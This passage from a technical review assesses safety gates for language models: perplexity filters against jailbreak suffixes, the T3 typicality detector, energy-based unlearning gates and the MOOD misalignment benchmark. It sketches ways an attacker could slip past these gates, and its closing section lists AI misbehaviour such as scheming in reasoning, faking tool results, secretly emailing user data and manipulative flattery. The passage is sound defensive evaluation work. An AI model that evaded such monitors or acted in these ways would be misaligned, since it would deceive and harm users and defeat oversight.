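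The filter also worked fairly well when the researchers made the search favour low perplexity. The new strings almost always passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the ten-token version, and they were hardly more effective than no attack. An attacker who alters an image can usually evade detection and still fool the model. Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods might make this possible for text too.

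The main drawback was false alarms. Of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot quality, the basic filter flagged 6.3% on average and the ten-token version flagged 8.9%, with a rate of 16% for one model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one ordinary request in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of refusing them.

These figures also show that perplexity is a poor indicator of harm. T was the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so about 6% of ordinary instructions had higher perplexity than any of those harmful requests. Lowering T enough to catch even one of the harmful requests would flag at least that share of ordinary instructions.

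### Why fluent harmful text has ordinary perplexity

A dangerous question can use common words in a normal order, and a language model's training text contains plenty of crime fiction, news and chemistry. The danger may lie in one or two words, and averaging over the whole prompt dilutes their effect on the score.

Suppose a harmless 20-token question has an average negative log-likelihood of 3 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 20. Replacing one word with a dangerous one that is 2 nats less likely raises the average to 3.1 and the perplexity to 22. Adding 20 tokens of gibberish at 10 nats each raises the average to 6.5 and the perplexity to 665. If the question were 200 tokens long, the same gibberish would raise the perplexity only to 38, so it helps to check short stretches separately.

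Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran a perplexity filter on fluent harmful prompts 3,000 times, across five thresholds, and it flagged none. For hand-written attacks, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.10 to 0.97, depending on the kind of prompt. At 0.10, an attack has lower perplexity than a harmless prompt about 90% of the time, so a filter that flags high perplexity would tend to flag the harmless prompts first.

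### Twelve measurements of a prompt

Trust the Typical, or T3, is named after the typical set. It uses three text encoders, each of which turns a prompt into an embedding, a vector scaled to length 1. Ganguly and colleagues take four measurements for each encoder.

They first draw a ball around each of m safe reference prompts, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. They draw another ball around the new prompt, but this one reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test. The measurements are:

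- Precision: 1 if the new prompt lies in at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density: the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by km.
- Recall: the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball. (This is unrelated to a gate's recall.)
- Coverage: 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside that ball, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if three reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and k = 1, their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 2.5 lies only in the third ball, so its precision is 1 and its density is 1/3. If the nearest other test prompt is at 2.8, the new prompt's ball has a radius of 0.3 and contains no reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 0. If the nearest other test prompt is at 1.5 instead, the radius is 1 and the ball contains the reference prompt at 3. Recall is then 1/3 and coverage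 is 1, although the new prompt has not changed.

Three encoders give 12 measurements in all. To learn what values are normal, the researchers split the safe prompts in half, measure one half against the other, and fit a model to the resulting values. One version uses a mixture of bell curves and scores a prompt by its negative log-likelihood. The other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the safe data.

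### The error rate in the T3 tables

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 by the safe prompts a detector flags, but the figures for T3 instead fit the definition common in image papers. Here, that definition gives the share of harmful prompts a detector misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones.

One of their tests has 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and the reported FPR95 is 4.35%. That matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. Another test uses OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, with 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones. Its reported FPR95 is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones.

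The F1 scores in the OR-Bench results also support this conclusion. F1 combines the share of inputs called positive that really are positive with the share of all positives that the detector finds. Several weak detectors have a best F1 of 0.8333. If safe prompts are the positives, a detector would get the same score by calling all 2,100 prompts safe.

The other tables probably follow the same convention, because on MaliciousInstruct, which has 100 harmful prompts, almost every system's FPR95 is a whole percentage. The figures below are therefore given as misses at a 5% false alarm rate.

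This reading undermines one of Ganguly and colleagues' main claims, that T3 reduces unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench by 75% compared with traditional methods. If the comparison fixes every system's false alarm rate at 5%, it shows that T3 misses fewer harmful prompts than those methods, not that it refuses fewer safe ones.

### Strong results on toxic text, weaker ones on plain requests

The first six test sets in the table contain toxic or hateful text, mostly from social media and online comments. The last six contain harmful requests to a chatbot. The comparison column gives the best AUROC among the guard models, including Llama Guard and DuoGuard, and two moderation services, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation system.

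| Test set | AUROC, T3 mixture | AUROC, T3 SVM | Harmful texts missed, T3 SVM | Best AUROC, guard or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.971 |
| Davidson | 0.987 | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.979 |
| HASOC | 0.920 | 0.963 | 18.6% | 0.948 |
| HatEval | 0.981 | 0.990 | 4.1% | 0.938 |
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.921 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.928 | 0.968 | 16.7% | 0.937 |
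| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.891 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.889 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.837 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 68.0% | 0.883 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.842 |

T3 has the best AUROC on five of the six toxicity sets, but on only two of the six sets of harmful requests. It does worst on XSTest, whose harmful prompts are short, plainly worded questions. The SVM version is only slightly better than guessing there, and at a 5% false alarm rate it would let through seven of every eight harmful prompts.

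Ganguly and colleagues overstate their margins over other systems. On OffensEval, they compare their 2.0% miss rate with 75.2% for DuoGuard, which they call the "best baseline", but Perspective API missed 51.7%. On Davidson, they compare 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, but Perspective API missed only 10.7%.

The scoring also put some guard models at a disadvantage. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers gave each answer a fixed score. With only two possible scores, there may be no threshold that accepts 95% of safe prompts without also accepting every toxic one, and Llama Guard's FPR95 was 100% on every toxicity set. When the researchers used its underlying probabilities instead, its FPR95 on HatEval fell to 48.6%.

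T3 also depends on its encoders more than Ganguly and colleagues suggest when they write that performance remained strong with different encoders. In their tests with larger encoders, of four and eight billion parameters, the SVM version missed about 40% of OffensEval texts instead of 2.0%.

### Energy and distance on the same test sets

Ganguly and colleagues also tried three older OOD scores on the same 12 sets. The energy score did little better than guessing. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.59, and it missed 92% to 100% of harmful texts at a 5% false alarm rate. (Guessing would miss 95%.)

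We can learn little from this result about the energy of a language model, because the score came from the logits of a classifier applied to text embeddings. The researchers trained such a classifier for the image detectors they adapted, to tell safe texts from synthetic background data. If the energy score used a similar classifier, its training would not have made its energy reflect harm.

The distance scores did better on toxic text. The distance to the nearest safe prompts had AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.84, and Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.73. But on harmful requests the ranking was often reversed. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, so harmful requests usually scored as more ordinary than safe prompts. The safe prompts cover many subjects and formats, so a short, tidy request can easily lie nearer their centre than a typical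 safe prompt.

### Style as an alternative explanation

In most of these tests, the harmful texts come from the benchmark and the safe ones come from collections of chatbot instructions. A detector that could only distinguish tweets from instructions would do well on the tweets in Davidson and OffensEval, even if it could not detect toxicity. Style alone was similarly enough to separate handwritten digits from clothing.

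Davidson and OffensEval both include tweets that annotators judged inoffensive, which would provide a direct check because a useful gate should accept them. WildGuardMix, another benchmark in the paper, also contains harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues again took their safe examples from the chatbot collections. They also counted every prompt marked as adversarial as harmful, regardless of its harm label. T3's AUROC on this benchmark was between 0.86 and 0.90.

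Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, trained on safe English prompts, works almost equally well in more than 14 languages. If the safe test prompts were also in English, T3 could catch a Japanese threat just because it was in Japanese. Language can't be the whole explanation, since the SVM version also scored 0.980 on the English part of one test set. But the results don't show whether T3 would accept harmless Japanese prompts. Feng and colleagues include unusual but harmless conversations in their benchmark to measure this kind of false alarm.

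OR-Bench provides better evidence for T3 because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. T3 reached AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934, so it can detect more than a difference between collections. But for this test the researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the results don't show how a gate fitted to general chatbot instructions would treat harmless questions that sound dangerous. DuoGuard scored 0.931 without that fitting, and Llama Guard missed 14.8% of the harmful prompts, while T3's mixture version missed 22.2%.

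The strictest test used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot answers in which people chose the better answer in each pair. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried, including T3 and the guard models, scored about 0.5.

This test removes differences in source, but it may also remove most of the difference in harm. People can reject an answer for being less helpful, and the two answers may differ by only a few words. Their embeddings had cosine similarities above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The result shows that T3 can't make fine distinctions between similar texts, but it doesn't prove that T3 relies only on style elsewhere.

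### Scoring one request at a time

T3's recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test. In their conference slides, Ganguly and colleagues compute these statistics over a mixture of test data. In a benchmark, this includes many harmful prompts from the same source, which tend to lie close together. A harmful prompt's ball is then small and contains few safe reference prompts, so the prompt looks unusual.

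This could explain the AdvBench results. AdvBench requests scored as more ordinary than safe prompts on both Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest safe prompts, yet T3 separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.96. T3 may have detected that the AdvBench requests resemble one another.

A deployed gate would rarely receive so many harmful prompts together. Suppose that k = 5, that there are as many test prompts as reference prompts, and that harmful prompts are packed 100 times as densely as safe ones around the prompt being scored. Coverage is 0 if the five nearest neighbours, counting both groups, are all test prompts. If 40% of the test prompts are harmful, about 98% of nearby prompts are test prompts, and there is an 89% chance that all five neighbours are. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the chance is 3.2%, compared with 3.1% if none were, so coverage would be almost useless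 for detecting harmful prompts.

Recall and coverage can't be computed for a single request, because there are no other test prompts. Comparing the request with a stored batch of safe prompts instead wouldn't restore the lost information. The request's ball would extend to its k-th nearest stored prompt. If the stored and reference prompts come from the same distribution and are equally numerous, the ball will contain about k reference prompts, however far away the request is.

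Precision and density still work for a single request, because they use only the reference balls. Ganguly and colleagues tested a version of T3 with only these two measurements on four sets. At a 5% false alarm rate, its miss rate was between 21% and 35%, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% for the full version. The AUROC fell less, from at least 0.997 to between 0.949 and 0.967. The full version did much better here than in the main results, where it missed 16.7% of RealToxicityPrompts. The set-up was probably different, so the comparison between the two versions is more informative than either set of figures alone.

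The expected recall for safe prompts also depends on batch size: it is k/n, where n is the number of test prompts in the batch. With k = 5, it is 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000 and 0.16 in a batch of 32. A detector fitted to values from one batch size would therefore be miscalibrated for another.

Ganguly and colleagues built a live version that checks a model's answers in batches of 32 while the model writes them. It added 1.5% to 6% to the running time, but that measurement doesn't show how well it detects harm in batches of that size.

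Using other people's prompts also has side effects. Many similar attacks sent at once would make each other easier to catch. For the same reason, the gate might refuse many similar harmless requests, such as questions from a class working on the same assignment.

### Curated safe data and disguised requests

Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference data for the HH-RLHF result. The chosen answers contain a lot of toxic material, including lists of profanities, so a detector that learns from them will treat such material as normal. They argue that T3 works if the developer curates the safe examples properly, and add that guard models also depend on their training data.

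The first part of this must be right to some extent, since T3 can't flag material that is typical of its reference data, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. According to the paper's appendix, HH-RLHF supplied a quarter of the 40,000 safe examples in the toxicity tests, where the SVM version scored 0.963 or more. (The main text lists only the other three sources.) So toxic material in the reference data did not prevent good results in those tests. The close similarity between the paired answers is at least as likely a cause.

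To show what curated data can do, Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 harmful requests that other researchers had disguised as harmless ones. They fitted it to 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions, and held out another 250 for testing. Each version of T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 and missed two of the 46 requests at a 5% false alarm rate.

This is evidence that not every fluent disguise will defeat a distance-based gate. But with only 46 requests, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. All 46 came from one method of disguise, so they may share a style that Dolly's prompts lack. That style may have helped T3 detect them, and so may scoring them together. A stronger test would add harmless requests in the same style and score each request separately. If T3 flagged the harmless ones too, it would be detecting the style rather than the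 harm.

Curation also can't help when safe and harmful requests have the same wording. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that T3 fails where the two overlap, and suggest using it to screen for clear outliers while a model that can reason about context handles the difficult cases.

### Energy functions trained on refusals

Some recent work on refusals uses the word "energy" for a different kind of score. *Energy-Driven Steering* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to score a language model's hidden state, the internal activations at each token. In the training data, helpful answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones are labeled good, while refusals of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones are labeled bad.

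For one good state h⁺ and N bad states h₁⁻ to h_N⁻, the network minimises

−log [exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) / (exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σ_i exp(−E(h_i⁻)/τ))]

where τ is a temperature. This pushes the energy of good states below that of bad ones. The loss again leaves the overall level of the energy undetermined, but that causes no problem here because the method doesn't compare the energy with a threshold. Instead, it moves the hidden state a small step towards lower energy as the model writes each token:

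h′ = h − η ∇E(h)

where η sets the size of the step. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the share of harmless prompts that the model answered on one difficult benchmark from 57.3% to 82.6%. Jiang and colleagues report that it did not make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The version published in 2026, *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, gives the same improvement.

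High energy here means a state resembles the labelled examples of bad behaviour, so the score is closer to a guard model's than to an OOD detector's. Training does not set the energy of states unlike any labelled example, so an unfamiliar request may have high or low energy.

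## Refusing on unlearned subjects: Distinguishable Deletion

The strictest standard for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, and the full training data may no longer be available, so researchers approximate the result. *Distinguishable Deletion* combines approximate deletion with an energy gate, which triggers a refusal when the model appears to no longer have an answer.

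### Deleting an answer and declining to give it

Deletion methods change the model's weights so that it stops producing the unwanted material. Refusal methods leave the weights unchanged and use instructions or a separate detector to block that material. Yang and colleagues argue that deletion often makes the model produce gibberish or invented answers, while refusal leaves the knowledge in the model, where a new attack may extract it.

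Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, object that the term now covers several tasks. A privacy request requires a model that matches one retrained without the data, a safety rule requires refusal, and a copyright complaint requires suppressing text. A visible refusal suits a dangerous subject but can undermine privacy. A model that had never seen a person's data would guess or say it didn't know. The gate in *Distinguishable Deletion* often returns a refusal citing copyright or privacy, which suggests to the user that the person's data was removed.

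### How deletion produces confident wrong answers

Gradient ascent, the simplest deletion method, lowers the log-probability of the unwanted answer y. At T = 1, this log-probability equals f_y(x) + E(x), so training can lower the answer's logit f_y(x), the energy E(x), or both. Lowering the energy works against a gate that uses high energy as a sign of forgetting.

In the earlier example, the logits are (5, 1, 0), with the unwanted answer first, and the energy is −5.02. Training might first bring the logits to (0, 1, 0), where no answer clearly leads and the energy is −1.55. But nothing in gradient ascent stops training there. Each further step raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the leading wrong answer gains most. At (−5, 6, 0), the model gives a wrong answer 99.8% probability and the energy is −6.00. A gate with its threshold at −3 would flag the query midway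 through training but accept it at the end.

Yang and colleagues observed this pattern on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. A model first learns all the answers and must then forget those about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Under many earlier methods, the model's highest token probability fell during unlearning and then rose again. In one example, the original answer was that an author's father was an estate agent and her mother a doctor. After one deletion method, the model answered that the father was a doctor and the mother a locksmith.

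Other methods produced strings of symbols. Even with SatImp, a strong earlier method, the energy rose clearly on some forgotten questions but on others stayed close to the energy on retained questions. An energy gate added to such a model would miss some forgotten questions.

### Energy targets from the model's own logits

Yang and colleagues instead train the energy directly. They apply the energy-bounded loss to every token of an answer, with a minimum target m_u for forgotten answers and a maximum target m_r for retained ones. They also train on the retained answers with ordinary cross-entropy, which helps preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

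Both targets come from the original model. At each token, the method sorts the logits of the whole vocabulary and splits them in half:

m_r = −log Σ exp(f_i), summed over the top half

m_u = −log Σ exp(f_i), summed over the bottom half

For a vocabulary of four tokens with logits (5, 1, 0, −2), the original energy is −5.03, m_r is −5.02 and m_u is −0.13. If the model should retain the text, the energy already meets the target m_r. If it should forget the text, training has to raise the energy to at least m_u, which is the energy without the two highest-logit tokens.

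Retained text always starts without a penalty, because the sum over the top half of the vocabulary can't exceed the sum over all of it. The retained term therefore only resists later increases in energy. A single hand-set target, such as −30, by contrast penalises every retained token with an energy above it, even if the model's prediction is already right.

The table shows how much forgetting 5% of the authors degrades LLaMA-3.2-3B. Extraction strength measures how readily the model completes the original answer word for word, so it should stay high for retained answers and fall to near zero for forgotten ones.

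| Retained target | Forgotten target | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | −10 | 0.846 | 0.036 |
| −30 | −10 | 0.746 | 0.036 |
| −25 | −5 | 0.790 | 0.016 |
| −30 | −5 | 0.692 | 0.010 |
| From the model's logits | From the model's logits | 0.928 | 0.035 |

The loss was larger in the one-billion-parameter version, where the best hand-set targets gave a retained score of 0.524, compared with 0.746 for the automatic targets. The temperature in the energy formula must also be chosen carefully. At T = 0.5 the retained score in the larger model fell to 0.538, and at T = 2 the forgotten score rose to 0.185.

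Because energy levels differ between models, a developer may have to recalculate the targets and the threshold after an update. Recalculating them requires the forgotten text, which the developer may have had to delete to comply with a privacy request.

### From token energies to a refusal

The gate averages only the k highest token energies in a response, with k = 5 in the main experiments, so that a few very uncertain tokens aren't diluted in a long answer. The method averages each answer's token targets the same way to set the midpoint threshold. Each refusal is a ready-made sentence with the user's question inserted.

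The system can't safely show an answer while the model is still writing it, because a later token may push the average of the five highest token energies over the threshold. Further tokens can't lower that average, so the system could stop early and refuse as soon as it crosses the threshold.

With LLaMA-3.2-3B and 5% of the authors forgotten, forgotten answers scored −12.08 on average and no lower than −15.63. Retained answers averaged −29.15 and scored no higher than −23.88. The threshold of −20.61 therefore separated the two groups without error.

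However, the published scores don't fit the rule as described. Averaging more of the highest energies brings in lower ones, so the score should fall or stay the same as k grows. In the results of Yang and colleagues, the average for forgotten answers instead rises from −12.37 at k = 2 to −12.08 at k = 5, and the average for retained answers rises from −30.16 to −29.15. Averaging the *lowest* energies would produce this pattern, so the test may have scored the tokens the model was most settled on rather than the least settled ones.

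Under the rule as described, a few uncertain tokens can trigger a refusal, while the reverse rule can let a response through because of a few very predictable tokens, whatever the rest of it contains.

### Results on three benchmarks

On TOFU, Yang and colleagues score forgetting, retention and language quality from 0 to 10. With LLaMA-3.1-8B and 10% of TOFU's authors forgotten, their method scored 9.55 for forgetting, while the best earlier deletion method scored 7.34. Their method scored 7.43 for retention, almost the same as the original model's 7.46.

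The language score favours the method's own refusals. Another language model assigns the score, following instructions to give high marks for relevance to refusals that address the question and only middling marks to those that don't. The method's templates put the user's question into every refusal, which helps to meet this standard. The method scored 8.68, against 7.65 for the best refusal-based alternative, but any other gate could use the same templates.

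The other benchmarks are WMDP and MUSE. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack. It is paired with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to measure retention. MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. The table compares the original models with models unlearned using SatImp and *Distinguishable Deletion*.

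| Test | Desired result | Original | SatImp | *Distinguishable Deletion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology accuracy | 25% (chance) | 64.6% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity accuracy | 25% (chance) | 39.2% | 29.6% | 27.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | High | 58.5% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| MUSE books, forgotten facts | Low | 58.3 | 0 | 0 |
| MUSE books, retained facts | High | 67.0 | 45.8 | 50.5 |
| MUSE news, forgotten facts | Low | 62.9 | 30.0 | 0.8 |
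| MUSE news, retained facts | High | 54.3 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

Retention was better than with SatImp but much worse than on TOFU. The model lost about a quarter of its score for retained facts on both MUSE collections, and about six percentage points on MMLU. The WMDP figures also measure the deletion rather than the gate. A gate that refused the dangerous questions would leave no answers to mark, so accuracy would be closer to zero than to 25%.

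### How hard it is to reach 100% detection

In its main result, the gate detected 100% of questions about forgotten authors on LLaMA-3.1-8B, whether 5% or 10% of the authors were forgotten. Much simpler gates come close. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) left the knowledge in the model and filtered its answers. One of their filters only searched for the names of the forgotten authors.

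*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the weights unchanged, but checks the user's question. For TOFU, its detector sums three signals: whether the question names a forgotten author, how closely it resembles a stored paraphrase of a forgotten question, and whether a trained classifier labels it private. If the total is high enough, another model writes instructions that steer the main model away from the answer.

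The table gives recall on TOFU. The gates ran on different models, and some checked questions while others checked answers, so small differences mean little.

| Gate | 5% of authors forgotten | 10% of authors forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Name search, Thaker and colleagues | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4 as a filter, Thaker and colleagues | 97.5% | 92.2% |
| Trained LLaMA classifier, Thaker and colleagues | 99% | 97% |
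| Three-signal detector, Wang and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| Energy gate, Yang and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The name search also left every retained question correctly answered, so it reached at least 92% recall without a false alarm. High recall means little if the filter also blocks retained questions. When Thaker and colleagues used an ordinary LLaMA-2-7B model as the filter, it caught 99.5% of the answers about forgotten authors in the 5% test, but only 9.9% of the retained questions were still answered correctly. Yang and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate with their 100%, although the energies of LLaMA-3.2-3B imply that there were no false alarms on the retained TOFU answers.

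Most TOFU questions contain the author's name, so a detector can work partly by looking up names. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes refusal rules for a series of unlearning requests, gives its comparison filter the names from all three TOFU forget sets. Looking up names can fail for real people, because two people may share a name, or a user may identify someone by their job and town instead.

The gate caught all 400 questions in the larger test, which would normally suggest a miss rate below about 0.75%. But these questions cover only 20 authors, and Yang and colleagues don't describe a separate test set of forgotten questions. The result mainly shows that training raised the energy on the questions it targeted, and is weaker evidence of how the gate would handle a new question about the same author.

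### A detector that treats forgotten text as familiar

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does test new questions. Its method, O³, trains a small add-on module to give refusals or wrong answers on the forgotten material, and uses an OOD detector to decide how strongly to apply the module. The detector's reference data is the forgotten text, so here the system acts when an input looks familiar.

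The detector measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the forgotten text at every layer of a separate language model and combines it with the input's similarity to the closest forgotten example. It compares the result with the range of values that forgotten text normally produces. Like the typicality test for images, this check is two-sided, so the module's weight is highest when an input's value is near the middle of that range. Unlike *Distinguishable Deletion*, this method requires no retained data.

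After three rounds of unlearning on TOFU, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 15.5% on the forgotten questions used in training and from 90.0% to 19.7% on new ones. Accuracy on retained authors barely changed, going from 85.8% to 84.9%. The method was much less effective at making a model forget how to classify requests about work, travel and home, with accuracy on new examples still at 42.4% after the third round.

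Near-distribution inputs were the hardest for this detector too. On the second TOFU request, it distinguished forgotten authors from retained fictional authors with an AUROC of 0.925, from real authors with 0.950, and from general facts with 0.991. On science questions, every AUROC was at least 0.994.

The decision rule also mattered. Gao and colleagues tested a version that applied the module fully when an input's value lay within the range seen in the forgotten data, and not at all otherwise. Accuracy on new forgotten science questions was 42.2%, compared with 14.0% when the module's weight could vary. A strict cut-off lets forgotten material through unchanged if its value falls just outside the range.

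However, the weighting formula as printed can't give the module a weight below 0.5, so the module would stay at least half active on unrelated questions. The high retained accuracy suggests either that the module has little effect on those answers at half weight or that the code differs from the formula.

### Attacks on instructions, but none on the energy

Yang and colleagues report that their gate still detected 100% of questions after an attack, while a method based on refusal examples in the prompt fell from 77.8% to 31.4%. This comparison is little evidence of how well the energy gate resists attack, because the attacks they describe add misleading examples to the prompt or cancel its instructions, and the energy gate has no such instructions to cancel. They describe no attack designed for their own method, and its language scores before and after are identical to three decimal places.

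The other tests of Distinguishable Deletion are more informative. They cover a French translation of TOFU, two published role-play jailbreaks, and one pass of retraining on the forgotten material. With LLaMA-3.2-3B and 10% of TOFU's authors forgotten, the forgetting score fell from 9.48 to 9.41 in French, 9.41 with the jailbreaks, and 9.12 after retraining. The energies stayed on the refusal side of the threshold under the prompt-based attacks.

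Retraining reversed more of the unlearning on the Harry Potter books. The scores for repeating passages and recalling facts rose from zero to 13.2 and 15.7. With the best earlier method in that test, they rose to 28.4 and 30.1, so *Distinguishable Deletion* resisted retraining better, though not completely. Some of the increase may be new learning rather than recovery, because the retraining used the forgotten text itself. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the books would show how much.

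Retraining requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods. This happened even when they trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information, so matching a clean model's outputs doesn't prove that the underlying ability is gone. Their remedy is to train a new, randomly initialised model on the unlearned model's outputs. Fine-tuning could also lower the energies of forgotten answers while an energy gate's threshold stays the same.

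None of these attacks was designed to lower the energy itself. Someone with the weights could search for a prompt that recovers the answer while keeping its token energies low, much as image attacks search for pixel changes that move a score. The result would depend on which tokens the gate averages. If it averages the highest energies, as described, padding the answer with predictable text shouldn't help an attacker. If it averages the lowest, as the published scores suggest, an attacker could ask the model to recite the alphabet first, and those predictable letters might bring the score below the threshold.

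### High energy and not knowing

Yang and colleagues write, in a summary for the ICML conference, that a model should give all tokens nearly equal probability on forgotten material, and that free energy measures this uniformity. But energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities. In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, if every logit is 0.34, all tokens are equally likely and the energy is −12.1. If one logit is 12 and the others are −2, the energy is again −12.1, but one token has a probability of 90%.

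In principle, then, training could raise the energy by subtracting the same number from every logit. The model would keep its answer and the gate would still refuse. The energy loss allows this outcome but doesn't favour it. At T = 1, its slope with respect to each logit is

∂E/∂f_i = −p_i

so a step that raises the energy lowers the most likely token's logit the most. The TOFU results suggest that the answers did become less likely. With LLaMA-3.2-3B and 10% of the authors forgotten, the average probability of a paraphrased original answer fell from 0.993 to 0.003. Subtracting a constant would have left it unchanged.

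In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues train the model's probabilities instead. They generate multiple-choice questions about a person and push the model towards giving every option the same probability. Adding the same constant to every logit can't satisfy this objective, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also distinguish removing knowledge from covering it with incorrect or irrelevant information, which can leave the original knowledge open to probing.

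The gate may also mishandle subjects the model never learned. If high energy means that the model has no settled answer, the gate may refuse a question about an obscure village and cite copyright or privacy, although nobody trained the model to forget the village. If the model instead invents a confident answer with low energy, the gate will pass it. Yang and colleagues don't test whether energy separates forgotten subjects from unknown ones.

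TOFU makes the distinction easy to overlook because it contrasts answers the model was trained on with answers deliberately erased from it. Thaker and colleagues found that their TOFU model generally repeated the original answers word for word. Ordinary questions are less clear-cut, since a model may have only partly learned a fact, and a poem can begin well in many ways. The energies for such questions could fall in the wide gap between the two TOFU groups, where the threshold lies. A direct test would add a third group of fictional authors that the model had never seen, along with open-ended requests, and report how often the gate refused each.

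### Questions that unlearning benchmarks leave out

Standard unlearning benchmarks test forgotten and retained material in separate questions. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) criticises this design and reports that 82% of the 72 unlearning papers it surveyed from 2024 used it. Small, harmless changes to the benchmarks could bring back supposedly forgotten information or sharply reduce performance on retained material. Methods were especially vulnerable to questions that involved both kinds of material.

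A question about both forgotten and retained subjects would be a good test of the energy gate, which can only allow or refuse an answer as a whole. Suppose a user asks for the birthplaces of one forgotten and one retained author. If the gate averages the highest energies, a few uncertain tokens about the forgotten author could also block the part of the answer that the model is allowed to give. If it averages the lowest energies, predictable tokens about the retained author could let the part about the forgotten author through.

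The *Position* paper also warns that these benchmarks encourage developers to fit their methods to the test questions. This is especially concerning when developers train and test on the same forgotten questions, as in TOFU. O³'s separate results for old and new questions are more useful here, although its new questions cover the same subjects.

The choice of measure can hide failures too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics* (2025) compares an unlearned model with a reference model using the likelihood each assigns to text the other generates. Methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual TOFU measures did not match the reference model on this test. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would fail a comparison with a retrained model, but argue that users who see only the filtered answers can't make that comparison.

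*Distinguishable Deletion* would probably fail such a comparison by design, since it makes forgotten subjects stand out so the gate can detect them. That may be acceptable for dangerous knowledge, where the aim is to withhold answers. But if a privacy request requires a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, a perfect detection rate would be evidence that the method had not met that requirement.

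## Escalating unusual conversations: the MOOD benchmark

A gate that escalates can let a conversation continue while a reviewer looks at it. The reviewer sees the model's answers as well as the user's prompts, and so can catch a model that flatters, lies about what it has done or pursues a hidden aim. Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for such gates. In their tests, OOD scores helped a guard model catch some kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data, but barely helped with others.

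### A training set with known failures left out

Developers train guard models on every kind of misbehaviour they know about, so it is hard to find a kind that is new to an existing guard model. If a tester did find one, developers would soon add it to the training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on data that excluded several well-known failures.

The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, the collection on which T3 failed. A language model wrote new responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each response was.

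Each of the seven test sets contains one kind of misbehaviour missing from that training set. Four also have unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks
- tasks in which the model pretends that a missing or failed tool worked (a tool is an outside program the model can call)
- tasks in which the model secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone
- coding requests that the model answers with insecure code

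The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, in which the model schemes in its written reasoning, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or gives the user subtly harmful advice to gain control over them.

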